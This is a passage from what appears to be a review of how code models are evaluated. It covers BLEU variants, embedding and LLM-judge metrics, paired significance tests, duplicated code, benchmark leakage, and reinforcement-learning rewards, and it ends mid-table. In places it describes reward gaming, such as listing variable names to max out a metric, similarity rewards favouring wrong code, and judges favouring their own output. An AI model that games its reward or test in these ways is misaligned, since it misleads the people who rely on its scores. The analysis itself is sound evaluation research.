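BLEU can also miss an improvement. In another experiment, Ahmed and Devanbu fine-tuned and tested CodeBERT on code in which generic placeholders replaced all the keywords, operators and punctuation. The model could no longer distinguish `+` from `-`, or an `if` from a `while`. Its BLEU score for Java was 18.72, the same as with the full code, and for Python it dropped only from 18.25 to 18.10. When they hid the names instead, the Java score fell to 11.41. Nearly all of the score on this test therefore comes from what a model can infer from names. Training a model to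 follow the logic of a function might hardly raise its score.

### Six versions of BLEU

Roy and colleagues studied one Java dataset and found corpus BLEU unreliable. CodeXGLUE covers six languages and computes a smoothed BLEU score for each summary, then averages the scores. A two-point gain may not mean the same thing on both scales, so for CodeXGLUE users the two-point threshold is a warning rather than an exact cut-off.

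Different versions of BLEU can give the same summaries very different scores. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues computed six versions on the output of five models. On a Java dataset called TL-CodeSum, summaries by a model named Deepcom scored from 12.14 to 40.18, depending on the version. The choice also changed the ranking of two other models, with Astattgru ahead of CodeNN by 27.11 to 26.04 on corpus BLEU but behind it on all the other versions.

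Bugs caused some of the differences. One set of summaries scored 51.98 with an early release of NLTK, a popular language-processing library, and 26.32 with later ones. An error in another release could produce values of over 700% in the calculation. Shi and colleagues reported the fault, and NLTK's developers accepted their correction. Shi's team also found papers that compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers, although the two sets came from different versions of BLEU, so a lead of one or two points was no evidence of a better model.

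To find out which version of BLEU to use, they had five people rate 300 summaries from 0 to 4 for how closely they matched the meaning of the reference. They then correlated each version's score with the average rating across many random sets of 100 summaries. The rank correlation was 0.54 for corpus BLEU, 0.81 for the version CodeXGLUE uses, which scores each summary separately, and 0.84 for the best version, which does the same but with different smoothing. CodeXGLUE's scores may therefore deserve somewhat more trust than Roy and colleagues' results for corpus BLEU suggest. But the raters judged similarity to the reference, so a high correlation does not show that the summaries were good.

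Changing how the code is prepared can affect scores as much as a new model does. Shi and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four common steps: replacing numbers and strings with placeholders, splitting compound names such as `getTextContent` into words, removing punctuation, and lowercasing everything. The score of a model called Rencos ranged from 20.21 to 24.21, a difference twice as large as the gain from CodeBERT to CodeT5. Across the four models tested, the recommended combination scored up to 25% higher than a model's worst combination, and unprepared code scored up to 18% lower than a model's best. Splitting names was the only step with a statistically significant benefit.

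The models' ranking stayed broadly the same across the combinations. Preparation is therefore a small problem when researchers run both models themselves using the same steps, but a serious one when they take the older model's score from a publication.

Changing the dataset altered the ranking. Rencos finds the most similar function in the training data and uses it to help write the summary. It was the best of the five models on TL-CodeSum, where about a fifth of the code is duplicated, but came third on a much larger dataset without exact duplicates. A lead on a single dataset may therefore reflect how well a model's method suits that dataset.

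### METEOR and embeddings

If BLEU is a poor measure of similarity, researchers could use METEOR instead. Mastropaolo and colleagues report that a later study by Xing Hu and colleagues confirmed that METEOR had the strongest correlation with human judgement, although people's judgements still matched one another better than they matched METEOR's scores.

Haque and colleagues went further and used embeddings to compare the meanings of summaries instead of their words. Two of their summaries, "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event", share only the word "the", so they score badly on any count of shared words. Their embeddings should still be close together, because their meanings are similar. SentenceBERT, the best of the embeddings they tried, followed the programmers' ratings more closely than BLEU did. The last row of the table shows how well the programmers' own ratings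 of similarity predicted their other ratings.

| | Similarity to the reference | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Programmers' similarity ratings | | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

SentenceBERT is clearly better than BLEU at measuring similarity, but only slightly better at identifying accurate summaries. This seems to be because even programmers' own judgements of similarity had a correlation of only 0.55 with accuracy (last row). SentenceBERT already comes close to that, so a better measure of similarity could improve on it only slightly. The remaining error comes largely from the references, which the same programmers had not found particularly accurate.

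Readers' opinions may not be the right target either. Stapleton and colleagues' comprehension experiment found no relationship between how well people understood the code and either their ratings of the summaries or the BLEU and ROUGE scores of the machine-written ones. A gain large enough for raters to notice could therefore still leave them no better at understanding the code, although an experiment of that size could easily have missed a weak relationship.

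### Summaries from prompted models

The models in Roy and colleagues' study dated from 2021 or earlier and had been trained to summarise code using developers' comments. Prompted models have not been trained in this way to match a dataset's style, which can lower their scores by many points.

The reference summary for the `area` function is "Compute the area of a rectangle". A prompted model might write "Returns the area of a rectangle given its width and height", which is correct and more informative. CodeXGLUE's version of BLEU gives this summary a score of 41, but gives 80 to the incorrect summary "Compute the area of a circle".

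*Enhancing Code Intelligence Tasks with ChatGPT* (2023) points out that scores based on similarity to a human-written comment do not show whether that comment or the generated one is better. This mattered less when models wrote worse summaries than developers did. But Crupi and colleagues' raters scored GPT-4-turbo's summaries well above the developers', so a large difference from the human-written comment may now be a sign of a better summary.

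The two-point threshold is unreliable for comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one, because a difference in style alone can change the score by far more than two points.

Research practice has been slow to change. In *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, Robinson and Kummerfeld looked at ten code summarisation papers from 2024. Six used only metrics that count shared words or word sequences, three added an embedding metric, and one used only human evaluation.

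### Scoring the summary against the code

The other way to deal with bad references is to compare the summary with the code, as SIDE does. Mastropaolo and colleagues tested how much SIDE adds to other metrics by using ten metrics, including SIDE, to predict the ratings in Roy and colleagues' dataset. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 5, each extra point on SIDE raised the odds of a higher rating for content adequacy by 63%, the largest effect of the ten. The simplest version of BLEU, which counts single words, had no significant effect once the other metrics were accounted for.

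The second-best measure was a very crude one, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the code, allowing for a one-letter difference. Each extra point raised the odds by 37%. It beat all the embedding metrics in the analysis, probably because a summary that uses the function's vocabulary is at least about the right subject. But it would be easy to exploit, since a model could score 100% by listing variable names.

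Robinson and Kummerfeld compared several approaches on the same dataset, including their own LLM judge. These are the rank correlations with the human raters' overall scores:

| Metric | Compares the summary with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best word-overlap metric | Reference | 0.31 |
| SentenceBERT | Reference | 0.36 |
| SIDE | Code | 0.38 |
| voyage-code-3, a newer embedding | Reference | 0.43 |
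| Claude as judge, without the reference | Code | 0.46 |
| Claude as judge, with the reference | Code and reference | 0.47 |

Claude did best, but its lead over the newer embedding was not statistically significant. SIDE was only slightly ahead of SentenceBERT, so looking at the code is not enough by itself to make a metric much better. All the correlations are modest, and disagreement among the raters limits how high they could be. None is high enough to determine which of two particular summaries is better.

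The judge was also poor at identifying what was good or bad about a summary. When Robinson and Kummerfeld had it rate only conciseness, it still marked summaries down for being inaccurate or too vague, and its scores mainly followed content adequacy. This would make it hard to tell that a training change had made summaries more complete but also wordier.

Judges may also favour their own work. Claude gave the highest possible rating to 92.7% of the summaries it had written. Some may have deserved it, but when nearly every summary gets the top rating, there is little room to measure further improvement. The GPT judge, by contrast, ranked the systems built on GPT-4 lowest.

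Cost is a smaller obstacle. At the prices Robinson and Kummerfeld report, having Claude judge all of the roughly 53,000 summaries in the CodeXGLUE test would cost about $1,270 for each version of a model, compared with about 11 cents for the embedding metric. They recommend using both during development, since the embedding metric does not share Claude's preference for its own writing, and using human raters for the final evaluation. Only human raters can show whether readers notice a gain of one or two points.

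## Separating the training change from setup, chance and leakage

A higher score supports a training change only if the change caused it. Published code models usually differ in several other ways, so their scores alone cannot show what caused the higher score.

### Fifteen models under one setup

To compare pre-training objectives fairly, Niu and colleagues gave 15 published models the same dimensions and trained each for 500,000 steps on the training portion of CodeSearchNet, a collection of 6.4 million functions in six languages. They left out the rest of the collection because the summarisation test comes from it. They fine-tuned each model three times per task, using a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in training) each time, and averaged the results.

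Three models came first on at least one metric for CodeTrans:

| Model | Java to C#: exact match | BLEU | CodeBLEU | C# to Java: exact match | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART | 64.64 | 83.76 | 86.41 | 65.43 | 76.18 | 83.92 |
| SPT-Code | 62.76 | 83.98 | 85.93 | 62.78 | 75.41 | 82.44 |
| CodeT5 | 62.93 | 82.32 | 86.68 | 63.38 | 74.20 | 83.65 |

From Java to C#, a different model wins on each metric, so the makers of each of the three models could have claimed that theirs was the best translator. From C# to Java, PLBART leads on every metric. CodeTrans has no tests to run, so none of these scores measures which model produces working code most often.

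Different models lead on the other tasks. CodeT5 has the highest summarisation score in all six languages. CodeGPT-adapted is best at completing Python, predicting 75.42% of tokens correctly. It was pre-trained to predict the next token, which is also what the completion test requires.

The summarisation ranking differs a lot from the one in the original papers. The last column averages the six languages.

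| Model | BLEU in the original paper | BLEU under the shared setup |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 19.77 | 18.23 |
| MLM+DOBF | 18.65 | 16.90 |
| CoTexT | 18.55 | 17.79 |
| ProphetNet-Code | 18.54 | 17.61 |
| PLBART | 18.32 | 17.56 |
| CodeBERT | 17.83 | 16.79 |
| SPT-Code | 15.0 | 17.87 |

SPT-Code rises from last place to second, and MLM+DOBF falls from second to sixth. CodeT5 stays first, but its lead shrinks from 1.12 points to 0.35. Anyone comparing the objectives by their published scores would have dismissed the SPT-Code objective.

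The translation ranking held up better. The published scores were 64.8 for PLBART, 63.7 for CodeT5, 62.18 for SPT-Code and 59.1 for GraphCodeBERT, and the four models rank in the same order under the shared setup. But *An Empirical Comparison of Pre-Trained Models of Source Code* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2023) earlier listed CodeT5's published score as 66.4, which would put it ahead of PLBART. The two figures probably belong to different versions of CodeT5.

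The amount of training data mattered in some cases but not in others. PLBART roughly matched its published translation score when retrained on far less code. T5-learning was originally trained only on the Java part of CodeSearchNet. When it was retrained on all six languages, with the model size unchanged, its exact match on repairing short functions rose from 10% to 16.58%. A gain like that could be mistaken for the effect of a better objective.

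The shared setup still leaves differences in training data and model size. Niu and colleagues reran pre-training for every model except CodeT5. If they used its published version, it had trained on more functions than the others, including some in C#, a language that CodeSearchNet does not cover, which may explain part of its lead in summarisation. Models with both an encoder and a decoder, such as PLBART and CodeT5, are twice the size of encoder-only models such as CodeBERT, so Niu and colleagues compare objectives only between models of similar size. CodeGPT-adapted's narrow win in completion is more impressive because it is half the size of the models it beat.

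### Sampling error

The 1,000 CodeTrans test functions are a sample, and another 1,000 from the same projects would give a somewhat different score. For a percentage p (written as a fraction) measured on n examples, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is:

```
standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)
95% margin     = 1.96 × standard error
```

For an exact match score of 63% on 1,000 functions, the standard error is 1.5 points and the margin of error is 3.0 points, so the same model could easily have scored 61% or 65% on another sample. If PLBART and CodeT5 had been tested on separate samples of this size, the margin of error for the difference between them would be 4.2 points, and PLBART's 1.7-point lead on Java-to-C# translation could easily be due to chance.

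They took the same test, though, which allows a more sensitive comparison. If a function is hard, it is usually hard for both models, so much of the luck in choosing the functions cancels out. McNemar's test uses only the functions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

```
z = (b − c) / √(b + c)
```

Here b is the number of test items that only the first model gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning two equally good models would show a difference this large less than 5% of the time.

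A lead of 1.7 points is 17 functions. If the first model alone is right on 31 functions and the second alone on 14, z is 2.5 and the lead is significant. If the counts are 81 and 64, the lead is still 17 functions, but z is only 1.4. Overall scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to publish the counts or the result for each example. A paired test is especially useful for small training changes because they often leave most outputs unchanged.

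### CARET's paired tests

*CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts. The method chooses among completions without changing the model, but the same statistics would suit a training change. It samples ten completions and favours the one that makes the code after the gap most probable. Wang and colleagues used exact match to compare it with a majority vote among ten samples, both using a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder.

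| Benchmark | Tasks | Right only with CARET | Right only with the vote | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 2,124 | 113 | 61 | 2.4 | 1.27 to 3.67 |
| RepoEval, lines | 1,600 | 130 | 11 | 7.4 | 6.06 to 8.88 |
| RepoEval, function calls | 687 | 52 | 7 | 6.6 | 4.51 to 8.73 |

On CrossCodeEval, a comparison that ignored the pairing would miss the gain of 2.4 points, because its margin of error would be 2.8 points. McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.00011, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

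The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. For CrossCodeEval, each round draws 2,124 tasks at random from the original 2,124, with repeats allowed, and calculates the gain on that sample, keeping both methods' results for each task together. The middle 95% of the gains from 10,000 rounds form the interval. The interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how small the gain might plausibly be.

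Wang and colleagues also accounted for running three tests, since each test adds a chance of a false positive. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, and all three results remained significant.

These statistics support only the comparison with the majority vote. CARET scored 33.99 on CrossCodeEval, while a single completion from the same model, given the retrieved code from both of CARET's search methods, scored 33.47. Wang and colleagues report no significance test for this difference of about 11 tasks. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the 687 function calls come from only eight projects. Tasks from one project tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 687 unrelated tasks would.

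### What a second training run could change

Niu and colleagues also tested their results for significance using approximate randomisation, which repeatedly swaps two models' outputs on randomly chosen examples and counts how often the shuffled scores differ as much as the real ones. They report significant differences between the models on every task. This cannot hold for every pair on every metric, because SPT-Code and TreeBERT differ by 0.02 points in exact match on Java-to-C# translation, which is less than one test function.

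Even where the differences are significant, a second pre-training run might not reproduce them, because pre-training starts from random weights and reads the data in a random order. Niu and colleagues pre-trained each model once, and their three seeds varied only the fine-tuning. A significance test on the resulting models therefore shows whether this particular PLBART would probably outperform this particular CodeT5 on similar functions, but not whether PLBART's objective would do better again from different starting weights.

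In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation by training 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of the data. They also compared checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one run, accuracy on a set of science questions varied by 1.7 points.

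Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between separately trained models (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A group that cannot do a second pre-training run can therefore report the scores of its last several checkpoints as a rough guide to how much chance affects a benchmark. If those scores vary by two points, a one-point gain needs more support. This does not fully replace a second run, because the two kinds of variation can be correlated but differ in size.

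### Signal, noise and the probability of the reference

Heineman and colleagues call the variation between late checkpoints noise. Signal is how widely a benchmark spreads out the scores of different models:

```
signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of the models
noise  = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / their average score
```

A benchmark has a high signal-to-noise ratio when the score differences between models are much larger than chance would produce. The ratio is often low for small models on programming tests because they solve so few problems that a few lucky answers can change their ranking.

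The alternative is to measure the probability the model assigns to a stored correct answer. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. If a model assigns the 12-byte reference `return w * h` a probability of 1 in 64, it scores 6 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. If a training change raises the probability to 1 in 8, the score falls to 0.25 bits per byte. The model may still write something else and fail the test, and its pass rate would then not reflect the improvement.

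Heineman and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 25 sets of training data. They also checked how often two datasets ranked in the same order with models of 150 million parameters as with models of a billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, pass@1 | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same order at both sizes, pass@1 | Same order at both sizes, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
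| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

Pass@1 on MBPP is a weak basis for choosing training data with small models, since guessing would give the same order half the time. Bits per byte on the same problems is much more consistent and doesn't require running any code, which is a strong reason to use a reference.

Heineman and colleagues used the same kind of score at both sizes, so the 95.3% figure shows only that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte, not how many programs a large model will get right. A dataset that happens to contain code in the style of the MBPP references will have an advantage at every size, and this advantage will count as signal. A model that has memorised the reference solutions will also give them a very high probability, so leakage can distort bits per byte even when the model fails to produce the solution.

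### A study that found no effect of benchmark choice

Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*, concluded that the choice of benchmark makes no significant difference. They ran 20 models with up to 10 billion parameters on HumanEval, MBPP and Mercury, three sets of Python problems with tests. In an analysis of variance, which compares differences between group averages with variation within groups, model size had a significant effect on pass@1 (p = 0.034) but the benchmark did not (p = 0.21).

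The models averaged 35% on HumanEval, 38% on MBPP and 47% on Mercury. Individual scores ranged from 0% to 73%, so a gap of 11 points between averages was not significant in the analysis, which treated the 60 scores as unrelated. But the same 20 models were tested on all three benchmarks, so their scores should be paired, as in McNemar's test. Comparing each model's HumanEval score with its own Mercury score gives a t-value of about 3.5, well above the 2.1 needed for significance.

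The analysis also answers a different question from the one a claim of improvement raises. It tested whether models score higher on one benchmark than another on average. Two benchmarks could have identical averages and still disagree about which model is better. Hasan and colleagues' own pass@1 scores include such disagreements:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 32% | 44% | 54% |
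| OpenCodeInterpreter, 1.3B | 59% | 44% | 56% |
| Phi-1, 1.3B | 52% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 46% | 56% | 67% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, 6.7B | 73% | 59% | 70% |

OpenCodeInterpreter is DeepSeek-Coder with further fine-tuning, so comparing the two shows the effect of a training change. The fine-tuning added 27 points on HumanEval at both sizes, but never more than three on the other two benchmarks. Phi-1 scores 20 points higher than the small DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval and 22 points lower on MBPP. Hasan and colleagues suggest that Phi-1's training data explains its uneven results. Fine-tuning on exercises that resemble HumanEval, training on its format, or leakage of its problems could each produce a pattern like this.

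### Duplicated code

Leakage can occur within a single dataset. Developers copy files between projects, so a random split can put near copies of the same file in both the training and test sets. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for such copies in ten datasets, counting two files as duplicates if they shared most of their names and literal values. The duplication rate was 6.6% for the Python files behind CodeXGLUE's completion test and 68.7% for Concode, a set of Java functions with descriptions.

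To measure the effect, he trained a simple completion model on JavaScript files and tested the same model with and without the duplicates. Accuracy was 55.1% with them and 49.1% without. On names, which are the hardest tokens to predict, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%, so about half of the model's measured accuracy on names had come from files it had already seen.

Duplicates also affected summarisation scores. A model that writes documentation for Python functions scored 13.86 BLEU with duplicates and 12.32 without. This 1.5-point difference is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the published CodeXGLUE results.

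Allamanis found that duplicates helped larger models more, presumably because they could memorise more. A change that only improves memorisation can therefore look like better completion, even when both models train on the same duplicated data. He suggests including a baseline that copies its answer from the most similar training example. If this baseline does unusually well, the test probably contains many duplicates.

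The most common remedy is to split by project, so that all files from a project go into either training or testing. In a large Java dataset, this reduced the share of test files with a duplicate in the training data from 24.1% to 8.9%. The remaining duplicates are files that developers copied between projects, and only a search for similar files will find them.

Whether to remove duplicates depends on how people will use the model. Allamanis argues that programmers paste repeated code instead of typing it, so a completion model will rarely have to predict a whole copied file. But he looked only at copies of whole files, and a completion test should still include single lines that recur within a project.

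### Leakage from pre-training data

Researchers can check a benchmark's own training and test portions for overlap. Pre-training data is harder to check because it is much larger and companies often keep it secret. If a fraction d of the test examples has leaked, the score is a mixture:

```
score = (1 − d) × score on clean examples + d × score on leaked examples
```

Suppose model A solves 60% of clean examples, and its developers add training data that contains some of the test. If the model now solves every leaked example but has not otherwise improved, leaking 2.5% of the test, or 25 examples out of 1,000, is enough to raise its score from 60% to 61%.

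*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) measured the rate of benchmark leakage into the training data of StarCoder, a model whose developers published that data. A program compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with millions of training files and flagged similar pairs, which experienced programmers then checked. The average leakage was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

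Leakage rates varied widely between benchmarks. QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty programs, had leaked completely because StarCoder's data included a copy of its repository. Without QuixBugs, the Python average would be about 2%. The rate was 1.8% for HumanEval and 0.4% for MBPP, and only one problem across all the translation sets had leaked. The study did not cover CodeTrans or any summarisation benchmark. A low rate for StarCoder also does not guarantee a low rate for later models, because StarCoder's data ends in 2022.

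Zhou and colleagues then compared scores on leaked and clean problems from APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. StarCoder with 7 billion parameters had a pass@1 of 4.4% on the leaked problems and 0.9% on the rest. They describe this as 4.9 times higher, but only 108 problems had leaked (1.1% of the set, although the paper gives 10.8%), so the higher rate comes from a few correct answers. Many of the leaked problems were on LeetCode, a website for coding practice, and well-known problems may also be easier, which would raise the score without any memorisation. The model still failed on most of the leaked problems, so training on an answer does not guarantee that a model can reproduce it.

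The program looked for near copies, which are only one form of leakage. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions and data generated by other models can remain after developers remove the exact originals.

Some recent models have memorised far more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which four base models each received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after answering.

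Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other HumanEval problems in their original order. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems and their reference solutions word for word, including a spelling mistake. The rate was 73.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. HumanEval's problems were written by hand, but this protected the test from leakage only until other people copied them.

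The study also recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked example as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66 because almost all the problems had leaked, so the corrected score is a poor measure of how well it can program.

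Leakage of HumanEval also affects translation tests on HumanEval-X, because a model that has memorised a solution may reproduce it instead of translating the program it receives.

### Dated and rewritten tests

One remedy for leakage is to use problems that appeared after the model's training data ends. When comparing an old model with a new one, the problems must be newer than the training data of both. Otherwise the new model may have been trained on problems that the old one never saw, and any resulting gain in score would look like an improvement.

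The protection does not last long because people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes. Even benchmarks with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for example when it is trained on another model's output. Allamanis observed that developers also paste old code into new files, so a recent date does not guarantee new code.

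Researchers can also rewrite a test so that a memorised answer no longer works. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The rewritten tasks may be harder, so a drop like this does not prove leakage. A claim of improvement depends on whether one model drops much more than the other. Here Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, so most of it remained after the rewriting.

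The same team found more direct evidence by comparing Kimi-K3.1-Pro with its predecessor, Kimi-K3, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. They looked for outputs containing rules that existed only in the hidden tests. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying each voice's range, and the newer model's output listed all four ranges that the tests checked. When the models were solving tasks normally, hidden rules appeared in 9 of 63 cases for the newer model and 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An LLM judge counted these cases, and some rules, such as the usual range of a soprano, could be guessed from general knowledge. But the older model could have guessed them too, so part of any gain between the two versions may come from exposure to the tests.

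## What happens when the score becomes the training target

Researchers can also train a model directly on the score. If they reward summaries for high BLEU, BLEU will usually rise, whether or not the summaries get better. A claim of improvement then needs support from a measure that the training did not reward.

### Rewarding an output for its score

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for the same input and a program scores each one. Training then makes the high-scoring outputs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the score the reward. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each output with the others in its group:

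```
advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group
```

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a model completes the `area` function four times and the reference is `return w * h`:

| Completion | Edit similarity | Advantage | Share of tests passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return w * h` | 1.00 | +1.2 | 1 | +1 |
| `return h * w` | 0.83 | −0.2 | 1 | +1 |
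| `return w + h` | 0.92 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| `return w` | 0.67 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Training with edit similarity as the reward makes the incorrect `return w + h` more likely and the correct `return h * w` slightly less likely. Rewarding passed tests instead makes the correct answer more likely and the incorrect one less likely.

Earlier evidence that a metric tracks quality may not hold once the metric is the reward. For instance, most of the correlations between BLEU and working code came from models not trained to raise BLEU, so a higher score usually reflected greater skill at the task. Training on BLEU favours anything that raises it, including changes that don't improve the code. Testing on new examples does not solve this, because a coding pattern that raised BLEU in training will raise it on new examples too.

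### Text similarity as a reward for summaries

Researchers turned to reinforcement learning for summarisation because ordinary fine-tuning does not match how the model is later used. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* explains that, during fine-tuning, a model predicts each word of the reference summary from the correct words before it. When it later writes its own summary, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by scoring the whole summary the model wrote.

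Two early systems, Hybrid2Seq+Attn+DRL and HAN, used BLEU as the reward, and a third, TAG, used BLEU or ROUGE. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers on rewards and recommend similarity as the main reward for summaries, reasoning that success means matching the reference text. They acknowledge that these rewards capture shared wording more directly than meaning.

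The recommendation fits the way benchmarks score summaries, but it brings the problem of poor references into training. Imitating developers' comments would probably still improve a weak model, but it could make a model like GPT-4-turbo worse, because raters preferred its summaries to the developers'. HAN was trained with BLEU as its reward, so its reported improvement in BLEU doesn't show whether readers benefited.

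A reward can also measure how useful a description is. CoaCor, another system in the review, rewards descriptions for how well they help a search program find the right code. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) applies a similar idea to reviewers' comments on code. One version of its model was rewarded for the semantic similarity of its comments, and another for the CrystalBLEU score of the code revisions that its comments guided. The median BLEU score of the comments was 7.05 without reinforcement learning, 7.68 with the semantic reward and 8.67 with the revision reward. BLEU was not the reward in either case, so these gains are better evidence of improvement than a rise in the reward would be, although all three scores are low.

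### Compiling and passing tests as a reward for translation

For translation, Masud and colleagues recommend running the code. In *CoTran*, Jana, Jha and colleagues (2023) give the main argument for this, which is that a translated program has to compile and behave like the original, while an approximate translation of prose is often good enough. They used two rewards to train a model to translate between Java and Python.

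One reward comes from the compiler, or from the code checker Pylint when the output is Python. A translation that compiles gets 2 points, and one that doesn't gets between 0 and 1, depending on how far into the code the first error occurs. Since a trivial program could compile, Jana and colleagues multiply the result by a factor that shrinks as the translation's length differs more from the reference's. If the reference has 100 tokens, a 100-token translation whose first error is at token 80 gets 0.79, while a 20-token program that compiles gets only 0.01.

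The other reward comes from tests. A second model translates the output back into the original language, and tests generated from the original program run on the result. This avoids having to translate the tests, but two models that both copied their input would get the full reward. PLBART copied its input in the back-translation experiment described earlier. Here the compiler reward should prevent copying, because Java code is not valid Python.

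Of CoTran's translations from Python to Java, 48.68% passed the evaluation tests, 14.89 percentage points more than for CodeT5, the model it builds on. Jana and colleagues attribute 6.62 points of this gain to a new way of splitting code into tokens, so the rewards did not produce all of it. The evaluation is at least partly independent of the training, because its tests came from the people who set the programming problems, while a program generated the tests used for the reward.

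In *EffiReasonTrans*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded translations for the share of tests they passed and for staying close to a target length. In Java-to-Python translation, computational accuracy rose by 27.4%. CodeBLEU, which measures resemblance to a reference translation, rose by 10.1%, so resemblance can improve without being rewarded. However, the model had first been fine-tuned with supervision on correct translations, which may explain part of the rise in CodeBLEU.

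The best argument for using similarity as a reward is that test results often give the model nothing to learn from. If every output in a group fails every test, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. A similarity score still separates near misses from outputs that are far off. Some systems add the two rewards together, but Masud and colleagues warn that a simple sum lets similarity make up for failed tests. They prefer to give the similarity reward only to code that passes, which avoids this problem but again leaves the model nothing to learn from groups where no output passes.

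### ASTOR

*ASTOR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of reward to train one model on four tasks. The model earned rewards for predicting a function's inputs or outputs correctly, writing code that passed tests, and writing unit tests that ran a large share of the code. For commit messages, which describe changes to a code base, the reward was the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. On every task, half of the total reward depended on using the required format. ASTOR shifts training towards tasks where the model's rewards still vary and where learning also helps with the other tasks.

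Commit messages are the closest of the four to summaries. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate them from 0 to 4 for whether they correctly explained what had changed and why. The judge saw the code change and the message, and its ratings played no part in training. These results are for models built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Average of the three | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
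| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 15.5 | 12.9 | 17.4 | 1.62 |
| Trained only to generate code | 28.2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 2.10 |
| Trained only on commit messages | 41.2 | 21.4 | 17.3 | 26.6 | 2.88 |
| ASTOR | 35.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 3.08 |

Rewarding similarity did improve the commit messages. The model trained only on commit messages gained 9.2 points on the average of the three metrics, and the judge rated its messages much higher than before. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, since even the model trained only to generate code wrote better messages.

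The reward and the judge rank the strongest models differently. The commit-message model has a higher average than ASTOR because its BLEU score is 6.0 points higher, but the judge preferred ASTOR's messages. This is a single reversal over 500 messages, without a significance test, and it did not recur with the other base model, Qwen3-8B, where ASTOR led on both measures. It is still a reason to avoid choosing between two well-trained models by the score they were trained on.

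Chen and colleagues suggest an LLM judge as a better reward for such tasks. The judge would then no longer be an independent check on the model, and training would exploit its errors as readily as it exploits BLEU's. Another judge or human readers would have to evaluate the result.

### Five rewards for code generation

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, made the most direct comparison by training the same four models on the same Python problems and changing only the reward. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. All four have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

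The training set had 1,438 hard problems. The researchers then measured pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP, versions of both with added tests, and LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems. The table shows the average percentage-point change across the five benchmarks, compared with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | What earns it | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
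|---|---|---|---|---|---|
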